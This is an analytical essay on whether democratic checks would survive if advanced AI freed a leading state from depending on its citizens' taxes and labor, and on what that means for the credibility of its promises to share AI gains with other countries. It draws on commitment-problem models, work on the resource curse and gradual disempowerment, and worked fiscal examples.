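# Whether democratic checks survive when AI ends a state's dependence on its citizens' labor

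## The question and the terms it needs

Some researchers who study advanced AI think one country could gain such a large lead in the technology that no rival could resist it. Some also argue that such a country should promise the others, in advance, a share of its gains. Whether foreign governments could rely on that promise depends partly on that country's domestic politics. In a democracy, voters, legislators and judges can hold a government to its word. But according to one argument, they can do this only because governments need their people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and AI could end that need.

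Suppose a democracy, the *leading state*, is a year or two from such a lead. It imports some of its chips, and rival powers are frightened enough to consider sabotage or war. Its president announces that once the technology pays off, a fixed share of the proceeds will go to other countries every year. In *AGI and World Government* (2026), the research group Forethought considered a similar case, in which the first project to build AGI (roughly, AI that can do most of the mental work people do) became a world government in all but name. Forethought thinks that possibility strengthens the case for giving outside countries major benefits and believable assurances about their sovereignty, since they might otherwise steal the AI models, take shortcuts on safety or launch strikes. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists more ordinary motives, such as countering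 a rival's influence in emerging markets and getting countries to accept common safety standards in return for access.

Nobody knows whether AI can give a country such dominance. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call the necessary capabilities speculative and note that a country seeking dominance would also have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. But foreign governments may act on the fear alone, so a believable promise would be useful even if no country ever achieved dominance.

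### A promise that falls due after power has shifted

The leading state makes its promise while it still needs other countries' components and restraint, but it has to keep it later, when it may need neither. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Both sides would gain from a deal, but one will later have a reason to break it, and nobody can make it comply.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the problem its standard form. Two states divide something of value year after year, and both know that one of them is about to become much stronger. Once it is stronger, it will demand the most that the other would give up rather than fight, and it cannot commit today to demanding less. In Fearon's model, the distrust comes from this situation, not from greed, misinformation or uncertainty about the other state's motives.

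His example is Russia before 1914. Russian military power was growing, and leaders in Vienna and Berlin feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. The Russians might have liked to promise restraint there, but Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". A stronger Russia could have pushed harder and Austria would have had to put up with it, so Russia would have been drawn to push whatever its wider aims were. (He does not think this logic caused the war by itself, only that it made Berlin more willing to risk one.)

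In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) calculates how much a rising state can credibly promise to others. Let *p* be the state's chance of winning a war and *d* the fraction of the total that a war would destroy. By fighting, the state can expect to secure *p*(1 − *d*) of each year's total, so it will never settle for less. The most it can credibly leave to others is therefore 1 − *p*(1 − *d*) of each year's total.

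An example with invented numbers shows how fast this ceiling can fall. Suppose a war would destroy 10% of the total, and the leading state's chance of winning rises from 50% to 95%. Before the shift, the leading state could expect 45% from fighting, so others could believe a promise of up to 55%. After the shift, it could expect 85.5%, and the ceiling drops to 14.5%. A pledge to hand over 30% every year is then no longer worth keeping. The other states can foresee this. They could expect 45% if they fought at once but at most 14.5% if they waited, so in Powell's model they fight, provided they care enough about the future.

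Powell holds the total fixed, but AI might multiply it. A seventh of a vastly larger total could still be more than half of today's, which would give other states a reason to wait. But the ceiling on their share keeps falling as the lead grows. If victory were certain and involved no losses, the ceiling would be zero, and they would get nothing however large the total. Patell and Guest describe dominance in nearly those terms, as a position from which conflict carries practically no risk.

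They also separate two problems that AI would make worse. They discuss a promise by the United States not to destroy other states, but both problems also apply to a promise to pay them. In what they call the *power shift* problem, a penalty that looks large now may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. In the *type shift* problem, officials leave office, and those who stay may come to want different things once dominance is within reach. Motives never change in Fearon's model, so a real promise would be less reliable than the one he analyzed.

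The leading state's offer makes some difference to whether a bargain holds. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *IAEA Solution*, model a race in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard, in return, agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The laggard can start racing again if the leader cheats, so this bargain can hold where a promise of money would not. When the prize for coming first is large, though, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A state close to dominance probably has too large a lead.

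### Why a democracy's word might be worth more

Fearon treats each state as a single actor, with no voters or courts inside it. Suppose instead that a government that breaks its promise suffers a penalty at home, *k*, because it loses the next election or a court blocks its budget. The most it can credibly promise then rises to 1 − *p*(1 − *d*) + *k*. In the example above, the 30% pledge becomes worth keeping again if the penalty is worth at least 15.5 points. Adding *k* to the other terms is crude, since the country keeps the money while its leaders take the punishment. As the leading state's chance of victory approaches certainty and its losses from war approach zero, the most it can credibly promise approaches *k*.

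The main reason for thinking that democracies make more credible promises than dictatorships is that a leader who breaks a public commitment can lose office for it. Scholars call this penalty an *audience cost*. But the credibility of a promise to pay in the future depends on the penalty the government will face when the payment is due. A foreign ministry that trusts the leading state's promise because that state has free elections today is predicting that its elections will still be free in ten or twenty years.

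The forecast would be uncertain even without AI. In *The Unconstrained Future of World Order*, Hyde and Saunders (2025) argue that domestic constraint on leaders has already changed in many democracies, especially the United States. They think this change undermines the country's willingness and ability to keep supporting international order.

### Six terms

*Democratic checks* are the institutions that can stop or punish a government: competitive elections, legislatures, independent courts and a free press. A check has worked, for example, when a judge orders a welfare office to restore a pension it wrongly cut and the office pays.

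*Dependence* is a state's need for something its citizens can withhold, chiefly taxes, work, military service and obedience. A city depends on its bus drivers because no buses run if they stay home. *Leverage* is the bargaining power that dependence gives citizens. The drivers use it when they strike together and win a raise. A state can reduce its citizens' leverage without reducing its dependence on them. If the law bans strikes and the police enforce the ban, the drivers have much less leverage, even though the city needs them as much as ever. Driverless buses would end the city's dependence on the drivers, and their leverage with it.

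A *rent*, in the economist's sense, is income well above what is needed to bring a resource or asset into use. If the owner of the only parking lot beside a stadium would open it for $5 a car but charges $60 on match days, $55 of that is rent. Most oil revenue is also rent, since a barrel often sells for far more than it costs to pump. A *rentier state* is funded largely by rents rather than by taxes on what its citizens produce. A town that pays for everything from a quarry's royalties and collects no taxes works this way on a small scale. Saudi Arabia is a rentier state that gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

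A *credible promise* is one that others can believe because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. A tenant who has put down two months' rent as a deposit can credibly promise not to wreck the apartment. The deposit makes this promise credible only while someone else holds it and it is large compared with what the tenant could gain by cheating.

### The argument in four premises

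*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is the best-known statement of the worry that AI could do to a state's politics what oil wealth is said to do. Extending this worry to promises abroad requires four premises.

1. Advanced AI could end a state's dependence on its citizens for revenue and force.
2. Democratic checks rest on that dependence.
3. Established democracies, and not only new or fragile ones, would therefore lose their checks too.
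4. Those checks are what make a democracy's promises to other states binding.

If all four hold, the leading state's promise to share its gains becomes less reliable just when the state is due to keep it, because the technology that produces the gains also replaces the people who could have forced the government to share them.

Each premise can fail separately. The first concerns what machines can do and who would own them. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages no longer needs workers, but it still needs the companies. The second concerns what keeps democratic checks in place now, which is easy to confuse with how they began. Taxpayers may have won parliaments their powers centuries ago without being the reason parliaments survive today. The third goes further than the second, because institutions can outlive the conditions that produced them. Norway was already a stable democracy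 when it found oil, and it has remained one.

Scholars dispute the fourth premise, which is a claim about foreign policy. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, report that allies' reliability depends on their strategic situation and their opportunities to renege, rather than on their domestic institutions. If that is right, the decay of checks would do little harm to the leading state's promise, but only because the checks never made it reliable. A reader who rejects one of the first three premises has grounds to trust the leading state more, but rejecting the fourth gives no such grounds, because a dominant state has about as large an opportunity to renege as any state could have.

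The conclusion also assumes that checks decay before or during the period when the payments are due. If courts and elections kept working for forty years after the state stopped depending on its citizens' labor, a promise to share the first twenty years of gains could be kept in full.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

"Losing democratic checks" can mean that a government abolishes them by cancelling elections, closing the legislature or dismissing the judges. The government then faces almost no domestic penalty for breaking a promise, and foreign governments know this because they can see the abolition happen.

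A government can also keep the checks in place but make them ineffective. It holds elections that the ruling party cannot lose, and its courts never rule against the president on anything important. Democracy Without Borders, summarizing a 2025 survey by the intergovernmental organization International IDEA, described elections and parliaments that remain in place while becoming less credible and effective, and gave Hungary at that time as the example. This case is more dangerous for other states because they may keep trusting a promise that nobody inside the country can still enforce.

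Checks already weaken for reasons unrelated to replacing workers. In its 2026 report, the V-Dem Institute, a research center in Gothenburg that rates the world's political systems, counted nearly a quarter of all countries as becoming less democratic in 2025, including Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. All three governments still depended on taxing people who work. Such dependence therefore does not guarantee that checks survive, which is consistent with the second premise, that checks cannot survive without it.

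The checks could also stay intact while citizens become poorer. Oil states show that welfare and checks can change independently, though writers on AI often treat lost income and lost political power as one event. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes at length, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country took in just over $8,000 of resource rents per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in power from the 1970s whom the population could not vote out. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea it fell from 263 to 109.

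The reverse could happen in a democracy with AI. Drago and Laine suggest that a state which taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind states that did not. A freely elected government could accept that reasoning, cut benefits and win reelection. Every check would still be working, but the government might break its promise abroad, because poorer voters have more reason to object to money leaving the country. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary when the United States stood to gain. If voters felt that way, *k* could turn negative, meaning they would penalize the government for keeping the promise.

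## The argument that AI would act on a state as oil wealth does

A government with enough oil can pay its soldiers and officials while taxing its citizens little. Several writers expect AI to reduce governments' dependence on their citizens in a similar way. They disagree about who would hold the power that citizens lost, and about how much human work AI would have to replace first.

### Why states and companies invest in people

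In *The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025), Drago and Laine use "powerful actors" to mean states, corporations and bureaucracies with enough resources to shape how other people live. They think powerful actors look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who holds power, either by voting or by threatening revolt.

The government of a country with many industries collects more revenue when its citizens produce more, so it has a reason to build schools and roads, keep the courts honest, and let people speak freely and start businesses. Similarly, Silicon Valley firms have offered engineers stock options, free meals and even laundry because a competitor might otherwise hire them. If AI can do the same work for less, governments and companies no longer have a financial reason to do these things. Drago and Laine consider the objection that some jobs are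 safe because customers will always want a human to do them. Most parents, for example, would rather have a human teacher. But a teacher needs a salary, and a state that earns nothing from educated workers has little reason to pay it.

The state would instead get its revenue from taxes on AI companies and the businesses that serve them. Drago and Laine suggest watching the mix of government revenue for this change. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They would take a shift toward the mix of an oil or mining state as a sign that the curse had begun. But their list of such states includes Norway, which they also present as a model of how to handle oil money. So a shift in the mix can be evidence that a state depends less on its workers, but not necessarily that its people are any worse off.

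People could also lose their influence over who rules if they could no longer threaten to revolt. In autocracies their influence comes from this threat, which Eibl and Hertog credit for the welfare states of most Gulf monarchies. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat would survive advanced AI. A ruler who gives way under pressure can return to repression later. AI could help the police spot nearly every serious opponent, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising.

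In democracies, citizens' influence comes from votes, and people who lose their jobs can still vote. Drago and Laine argue that people without money struggle to make demands and that the incentives AI creates would pull states toward authoritarian rule. Their argument may explain why a government would want to attack elections, but not how the attack would succeed in a country where judges, officials and opposition parties still resist.

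The intelligence curse is therefore better supported as a claim about spending on people than as a claim about democratic checks. Researchers who study oil make a similar distinction. Economists use *resource curse* for the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty. The *political resource curse* is the hypothesis that resource rents make a country less democratic or keep it from becoming democratic. Drago and Laine expect AI to do both kinds of damage, but their point about schools and salaries supports only the economic kind.

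Drago and Laine also expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, ministries and army, whereas AI and robots could eventually do all of that work, and would keep getting better at it. Oil also runs out or loses its market, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries. Saudi Arabia is trying to do this through its Vision 2030 plan, and Drago and Laine are not surprised that the kingdom has tried to reform its treatment of women at the same time. A state that lived on AI would not have the same pressure to diversify.

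Countries have escaped the resource curse in two ways, according to Drago and Laine. Some had institutions good enough to ensure that the money benefited the public. Others built a diversified economy that ran on human labor. AI that replaced labor would close off diversification, because people would no longer be the better investment in any industry. For this reason, Drago and Laine want inventors to concentrate on technologies that keep people economically useful. An established democracy that failed to keep its people economically useful would have to rely on its institutions alone, and whether those institutions would last is the point in dispute.

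In their essay on the social contract, Drago and Laine grant that inertia in cultures and governments limits the effect of incentives. Over long periods, though, they expect incentives to outweigh it, because states that ignore them lose ground to states that follow them. One of their examples is ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power spread more widely.

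This reasoning assumes that states have serious rivals, and Drago and Laine expect several AI powers rather than one. A leading state without rivals could keep spending on its people and honoring its promises abroad without falling behind anyone, but no competitor would punish it if it did neither.

### A loss that nobody has to plan

Drago and Laine describe powerful people and organizations that stop caring about everyone else. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that citizens could lose control even if nobody set out to take it from them. They think people keep governments and economies working in their interest partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, and partly because those systems need human work and cooperation. They suggest this need may matter more than voting, but is hard to notice because no society has ever been without it. They examine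 three places where AI could remove that need.

On taxes, they agree with Drago and Laine that a state living on AI profits would have less reason to develop its people's skills. They say more about the police and the army, arguing that a government cannot badly mistreat the people who protect it, or the part of the population those people come from, because its protectors might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else did. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse an order. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance could let a government break up a protest before it had any effect.

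Their third case is the law, which people now write, interpret and enforce. If AI systems drafted the statutes and helped judges apply them, the law might become too complicated for anyone to use unaided. A pensioner could still sue the welfare office over a wrongly cut pension, but she and the judge might both need an AI to explain the rule at issue. This case bears most directly of the three on democratic checks, because courts are one of those checks. It could happen even under a government that supported the courts.

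Kulveit and colleagues think such a state might look like a success for some time. Crime and petty corruption could fall while public services improved, and a foreign government would see every institution still in place. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and oversight boards would struggle to control the systems that carried out policy.

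They also argue that losses in one part of society speed up losses elsewhere. A company that replaces its workers with AI grows richer, and it can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. If it wins rules that make further replacement easier, it grows richer again. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

Attempts to fix this, such as taxing AI companies to pay every citizen an income, could make things worse. Citizens could buy what they need, but only by relying on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this would give the state more leverage over its people. It could, for instance, threaten to stop the payments. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, because in many democracies they live largely on state pensions and politicians still work hard for their votes. But pensioners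 share a country with workers who pay taxes and expect pensions of their own, so their case does not show what would happen if almost everyone lived on payments from the state.

### How much dependence would have to go

In *The AI curse*, Holmes (2026), a law professor at New York University, argues that democracy is in danger as soon as elites become *less* dependent on ordinary people, even if they still need them for some things. AI could therefore threaten democracy without making most people useless, which it may never do. Holmes thinks elites' dependence began to decline long before AI. Professional soldiers, contractors and drones now fight many wars that would once have required mass armies, and decades of automation have left many workers feeling that their contribution is optional.

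If this is right, the argument's first premise is much easier to satisfy, because AI only has to reduce dependence. But the second premise is harder to defend, because Holmes has to assume that checks weaken as dependence shrinks, and they might instead stay strong until very little dependence was left. Partial automation can even increase some people's leverage. If a city replaced its bus drivers but still needed a dozen mechanics, those mechanics could stop every bus by striking. A country could therefore keep some powerful groups of workers while most of its citizens had no labor left to withhold.

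Holmes also describes a kind of dependence unrelated to labor. Industrial cities built sewers and cleaned their water partly because disease spread from poor districts to rich ones. AI would not change this by itself. A family that employed only robots could still catch cholera from its neighbors, unless it moved away from other people. But a shared interest in clean water does not enable anyone to force a government to obey a court.

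Holmes worries about a society that lives on stipends for nearly the same reason as Kulveit and colleagues. Unlike workers who pay taxes, people on a stipend cannot withhold their labor or money. He thinks people still have some leverage for now where companies want to build data centers, which need land, water, electricity and local permission. In a Gallup survey from March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed having one in their area. But this leverage lasts only while the law requires local permission, and a determined government could take the land by eminent domain (the power to force a sale), override local planning rules or use emergency powers over the electricity grid.

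Myerson (2026), a Nobel laureate in economics, is more specific about whose work is at risk in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when some people (*networkers*) could work from home over the internet while others (*caretakers*) had to be physically present. Networkers take in text, data and images, apply what they know, and produce more text, data and images, which is what companies train AI models to do. Many networkers hold well-paid jobs guiding large organizations.

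Myerson contrasts AI with the inventions of the nineteenth century. Motors replaced human muscle, while electric circuits made human brains more useful by carrying information quickly over long distances. Many more people then found work processing information, and he thinks the growth of this literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI could reverse the trend. If administration no longer required many paid staff, companies and government departments could grow larger while fewer people directed them. The people who lost influence would include those who now run the state from day to day and are well placed to notice and resist an abuse of power. In this account, nurses and plumbers would stay useful for longer than lawyers and civil servants.

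Myerson wants countries to strengthen the local foundations of their political institutions before this happens. He has long thought these foundations important, and the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Conversation with Roger Myerson* (2025) summarizes his view that local democracy holds democracies together. The remedy also suits a world in which the remaining jobs are mostly local. Local officials can't make a national treasury pay what it owes foreign governments, so strong local institutions would help those governments only if they kept national elections competitive, for example by giving opposition politicians somewhere to build a record. Myerson adds that caution will be most needed in the countries that adopt AI first, which would include the leading state.

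### Competition between states, and bargaining within them

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Von Knebel (2026) reviews research on three advantages democracies have had in competition with dictatorships, and considers whether those advantages would survive automation. First, democracies seem to grow richer, and one estimate he cites is that becoming a democracy raises GDP per person by about 20%. Second, they have tended to win their wars, perhaps because they choose them more carefully. Third, they make better use of information, whereas Soviet planners could never process enough of it to run an economy from the center.

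He thinks democracies are most likely to lose their advantage in handling information. AI could let a dictatorship process enormous amounts of data centrally, and a government that ignored privacy could pool all of it. He is less sure about the other advantages, because researchers disagree about whether democracies innovate more. He also warns that modern democracy is too recent to provide many cases. Even if he is right about all three advantages, the argument applies mainly to democracies struggling to keep up. The leading state would already have won the competition, so rivals could hardly force it to abandon elections to survive.

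Part of von Knebel's argument does apply to the leading state. If AI made a country more unequal, voters would have more to gain by taxing the rich, and the rich would have more to lose from elections. The rich would also need the rest of the population less, as workers and as soldiers. Von Knebel suggests that they might still provide basic services, as Gulf governments do, to keep people content. He thinks autocracies of this kind could be the most stable of all, with little unrest at home and nobody able to hold the government to a promise.

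He leaves open whether the comparison with oil is sound, and in his account much of the answer depends on whether the rich can move their wealth. Owners who can take it abroad have less to fear from voters and can tolerate democracy, because a government that taxes them too heavily will drive them away. Nobody can move an oil field, so its owners have much more to fear from a democratic government. Von Knebel expects AI wealth to be hard to move as well. Data centers and power stations are, but a company can quickly copy a trained model to another country.

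The Oxford economist Carvalho thinks the profits could move too (*The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, 2025). An AI company could place its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its own subsidiaries for using it, so that little profit appeared where customers lived. Carvalho expects this to hurt countries other than the United States most, because they would lose income tax from displaced workers and be unable to tax the foreign companies that displaced them. These countries would most need a promise to share the gains.

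Carvalho's essay explores what he calls a tail risk, a very bad outcome that is possible but unlikely. He argues that even in the United States, income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed support. The government would have to "strike a deal" with the AI companies for money, and in return the companies would gain a say over what it financed. They could also punish critics by denying them the best AI systems. Carvalho's state has to bargain because it is short of money, unlike the state Drago and Laine imagine, which grows rich on AI and neglects its people.

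A family that owns a car factory pays several kinds of tax as it sells cars, hires workers and buys what it needs. Carvalho supposes that the family converts the factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and clean its house. Nothing passes through a market, so there are no sales or wages to tax. A leading state that lost its tax revenue this way might break its promise to other countries because it could not pay, even if its courts and elections worked well.

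Carvalho also compares these owners with feudal lords, who treated peasants harshly but depended on them for food. Owners of capable robots would not need other people even for that. He accepts that cheap AI would make his scenario milder, because no small group of companies could control access to advanced AI if anyone could run it. He was writing in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that cost far less than investors had expected. But Carvalho points out that workers would lose their bargaining power however many companies sold the machines that replaced them.

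### Where AI differs from oil

The comparison with oil supports the worry only to the extent that AI income resembles oil income. Some differences between the two increase the danger, and others reduce it.

Unlike oil, AI does not run out. This makes the danger greater because, as Drago and Laine argue, its owners never have to prepare for a future without it. But chips wear out and become outdated, and data centers need constant electricity. A state living on AI income would therefore still depend on whoever supplies the chips and electricity, including any foreign suppliers. The suppliers' leverage over the state would help them more than it would help citizens.

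AI's ability to replace soldiers and officials matters more. Oil money can pay soldiers well, but they can still refuse to fire on a crowd. It can also pay informers, but only so many. According to Lionel Page's *AI and democracy* (2026), East Germany's secret police in its last years had around 90,000 employees and about 190,000 informers for a population of 16 million, or roughly one employee or informer for every 60 people. AI could watch everyone far more cheaply. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the systems reduced it.

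Automated enforcers also have weaknesses. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because hackers can attack from abroad, AI agents have no loyalty to a regime and may break its laws, and mass job losses would make more citizens angry. Von Knebel notes that groups outside the state may also obtain autonomous weapons. These dangers are real for a dictator, but they would do little to restore democratic checks. A soldier who refuses to fire on protesters gives them some protection, while a hacker who takes control of a drone may have no interest in elections.

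AI also differs from oil in who owns it, which could help or harm democratic checks. In most oil states the government controls the oil, so the money goes directly to the ruler. AI income would go first to private companies, as it does now. A company with its own lawyers, money and technology might resist a president who tried to rule without the courts. It might equally buy the president's favor, as Carvalho fears, or merge with the security services. In either case the struggle would be between the government and the companies, and citizens would affect it only as far as they could still vote or refuse to cooperate.

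*Position* (2026) proposes that legislators claim some of this money by taxing *tokens*, the small units of text that AI models process, before governments lose every incentive to look after their citizens. This might write the public's share into law while voters could still demand it. But the tax would also give the state the kind of income that makes oil wealth a concern, so the benefit would last only as long as the institutions that decided how to spend it. The paper also overstates the oil case by saying that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's steep fall in child mortality.

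Oil states sell mainly to foreigners, so they can prosper while their own people have little to spend. AI companies also sell at home, which may give them a reason to keep ordinary customers with money to spend. Drago and Laine expect this reason to fade as companies come to trade mostly with one another and with the state, on projects that might range from controlling territory to colonizing Mars. Holmes thinks exports, government purchases, credit or payments to households could keep demand up. If either view is right, the need for customers would slow citizens' loss of leverage but not prevent it.

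The difference between AI and oil that most favors democracy is that citizens can use AI themselves, including to check what politicians tell them. Page imagines voters using AI agents to compare a politician's claims with the evidence and with the politician's statements from years before. He describes an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to investigate political questions became better at telling true information from false. Ordinary internet searches produced about the same gain, so AI may save voters effort more than it improves their judgment. Page adds that the benefit depends on AI agents serving their users and not the companies that make them. In *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?*, Etzioni raises the related question of whether control over AI is growing faster than access to it.

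Citizens in Brazil were early users of AI to monitor politicians. In 2016 a group of activists launched a program called Rosie to search the expense claims of members of parliament and publish the suspicious ones. Rosie quickly did work that would have taken people a very long time. But it could only flag claims, and punishing a politician still required a court or an election that the politician could lose.

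## How far AI could free a state from taxpayers, soldiers and officials

To stop depending on its citizens, a state would have to replace their taxes, their service in the army and police, and their work in government offices. A government that drew all its money from AI companies would still need people if only people could guard its buildings or run its pension offices. The state would also need sites for data centers, which residents in many places can block.

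### What governments live on now

In fiscal 2025 the US federal government collected $5.2 trillion. Individual income taxes supplied 51% of it and payroll taxes another 33%, according to figures in the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). Corporate income taxes brought in 9% and customs duties 4%. Wages make up the largest part of what the individual income tax covers, but it also falls on dividends and capital gains, so not all of the 84% from individuals is a tax on work. Among rich countries more widely, the OECD (2025) found that employees' earnings were the main source of income tax in all 29 it studied, although their share fell in most of them between 2011 and 2023.

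The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) compares countries on a common basis. It counts taxes at every level of government, including the property and sales taxes that American states and towns collect.

| Share of tax revenue in 2023 (%) | OECD average | United States | Norway | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 23.7 | 40.0 | 23.0 | 31.1 |
| Social security contributions | 25.5 | 23.5 | 22.2 | 15.6 |
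| Consumption | 31.3 | 16.6 | 23.0 | 26.2 |
| Corporate profits | 11.9 | 8.6 | 28.8 | 21.5 |
| Property and other | 7.7 | 11.4 | 2.9 | 5.6 |

Even Norway, with its oil, gets 45% of its taxes from personal incomes and social security contributions. That figure excludes the state's earnings from its own oil fields and wealth fund, which are not taxes. Colombia had the highest corporate share of tax revenue in the OECD, at 32%, but its total tax revenue fell from 22.1% of GDP to 19.9% the next year, mostly because companies paid less.

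Drago and Laine would read a shift toward corporate taxes as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. American revenue has recently moved the other way. Corporate receipts fell by 15% in fiscal 2025 while individual income taxes rose by 9%, and CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) shows corporate receipts still falling in the first eight months of fiscal 2026. But part of the 2025 fall came from a new law that lets companies deduct more of what they invest. This deduction lowers corporate revenue just when companies are buying the machines that might replace workers, so the shift toward corporate taxes could appear years after the curse begins.

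The federal government also depends on lenders. It borrowed about 27 cents of every dollar it spent in fiscal 2026, based on figures in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). It had tried to raise more from tariffs, but the Supreme Court struck down many of them and the Treasury had to refund $145 billion. A government that wants to rely on a new source of revenue may need its courts' approval.

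### A budget of 100 units

A hypothetical country can illustrate who would pay taxes as machines took over more of the work. Its national income is 300 units, and its government raises 100 in taxes, in a mix close to the OECD average. Workers earn 180, or 60%, and pay 50 in income tax and social security contributions. Owners of capital earn the other 120 and pay 12 in taxes on profits. Consumption taxes bring in 30, and property and other taxes 8.

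Now suppose labor's share of income falls from 60% to 20% while total income stays the same. Workers earn 60 units and owners earn 240. If tax rates do not change, the government is 21 units short. It can fill the gap by taxing profits more, and it may also decide to replace half of the 120 units workers lost.

| Revenue from | Before | Labor's share falls, same tax rates | Profit taxes fill the gap | State also replaces half the lost wages |
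|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 50 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Consumption | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Profits | 12 | 24 | 45 | 105 |
| Property and other | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 100 | 160 |

Just to fill the gap, the government has to raise its tax on profits from 10% to about 19%. If it also supports the displaced workers, it needs a rate of about 44%, and owners then supply two thirds of its revenue. A state that supported displaced workers would therefore depend more on the owners of AI than one that didn't.

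The table optimistically assumes that people buy as much as before. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes that households spend 85% of their income from work but only 35% of their income from capital. At those rates, consumption in the example would drop by nearly a third before any support for displaced workers, and the tax on it would raise 21 units instead of 30. Support payments would restore some of that spending, but any tax people paid out of them would only return part of the government's own money.

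Owners would also react to a higher tax. According to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated that a 15% tax on capital income in Britain would reduce household income by more than twice the amount it raised.

The government could try to get more out of the remaining workers, but there is a limit. *Position* takes a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that labor taxes can raise, as a share of GDP:

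(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable earnings shrink when the tax rate rises. With ε set at 1 for illustration, the limit is 37.5% of GDP when capital takes 40% of income, and about 17% when capital takes 80%. The average OECD government now raises 33.7% of GDP from all its taxes.

Korinek and Lockwood therefore favor taxing consumption while humans do most of the consuming. They also consider a later stage in which AI systems would consume resources as well as produce them, and governments would have to decide how much of the AI capital to take.

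Growth would make all of this easier to afford. If the invented country's income doubled to 600 units while labor's share fell to 20%, the old tax rates would raise about 157 units, assuming that consumption and property taxes also doubled. The extra 57 units would nearly cover the 60 that workers lost in wages, but taxes on work would fall from half of revenue to about a fifth. The first premise could therefore hold even if workers were hardly any poorer.

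### Why AI profits are harder to collect than oil royalties

An oil company usually has to buy drilling rights from the government. Training an AI model requires no comparable license, and the model's owner can book the profits abroad, as Carvalho warns.

Wossnig argues that those profits would come from trained models and trusted brands. Anyone can rent roughly similar chips, so competition keeps down the return on hardware. Models and brands are much harder to copy, so their owner can charge more than the service costs to provide, and this markup is the rent. British customers of a company such as OpenAI sign contracts with its Irish branch or its American parent, so their payments leave Britain.

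He simulates a future Britain that has automated nearly all its work with foreign AI. He sets the rent at a quarter of the value that the cognitive part of the economy adds, which comes to about 13% of national output. The British operation pays this rent to the foreign owner as a license fee and deducts the fee from its taxable profit, so almost none of it is subject to corporate tax. If Britain does nothing, the owner spends the money on British shares and ends up holding about 70% of the country's capital.

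Other taxes do better, but none comes close to replacing what Britain collects today. A 15% tax on income from robots raises 1.5% of output but leaves the rent untaxed. A 10% levy on AI revenue raises 3.7% and limits the foreign owner to about half of the capital. A 30% tax on the license fee when it leaves Britain, with the proceeds given to citizens, raises 4%, though tax treaties commonly cap such charges well below that rate. Wossnig's full package of domestic taxes raises 5.2% of output, which would supply about a seventh of the 35% of GDP that Britain collected in taxes in 2023.

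These numbers depend on an assumed rent that Wossnig considers low. If the rent grew along with automation, it could reach a quarter of output, or nearly half in the extreme case. The 70% figure also assumes that the foreign owner can buy only British assets with its earnings. If it could also buy British goods and ship them home, it would own less of the country. The rent may also never appear. The leading AI companies were still losing money when he wrote, and the rent would shrink if enough competitors sold models of similar quality. Customers would then pay lower prices, and the state would have no concentrated profit to fund itself from.

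The leading state is in a much better position than Britain because the AI companies are its own. When Wossnig assumes a domestic owner instead of a foreign one, the rent stays in the country and the problem becomes inequality. The Gini coefficient of wealth, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one household owns everything, is about 0.60 with a domestic owner and 0.54 with a foreign one. A 5% wealth tax brings it back to roughly 0.54, since the owners live where the government can tax them. The first premise is therefore most plausible for the leading state, which is also the country whose promise matters most. Carvalho expects the countries that import their AI to suffer most, and they would have little to bargain with.

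### Depending on companies instead of citizens

Ireland already gets more than a fifth of its tax revenue from companies, many of them foreign. *Corporation tax receipts jump to €4.9bn in September as multinationals pay early* (McNally, 2026) reports that multinationals paid some of their tax early, which raised September's receipts. The finance department had to lower its forecast for the months ahead, even though the companies had done nothing hostile.

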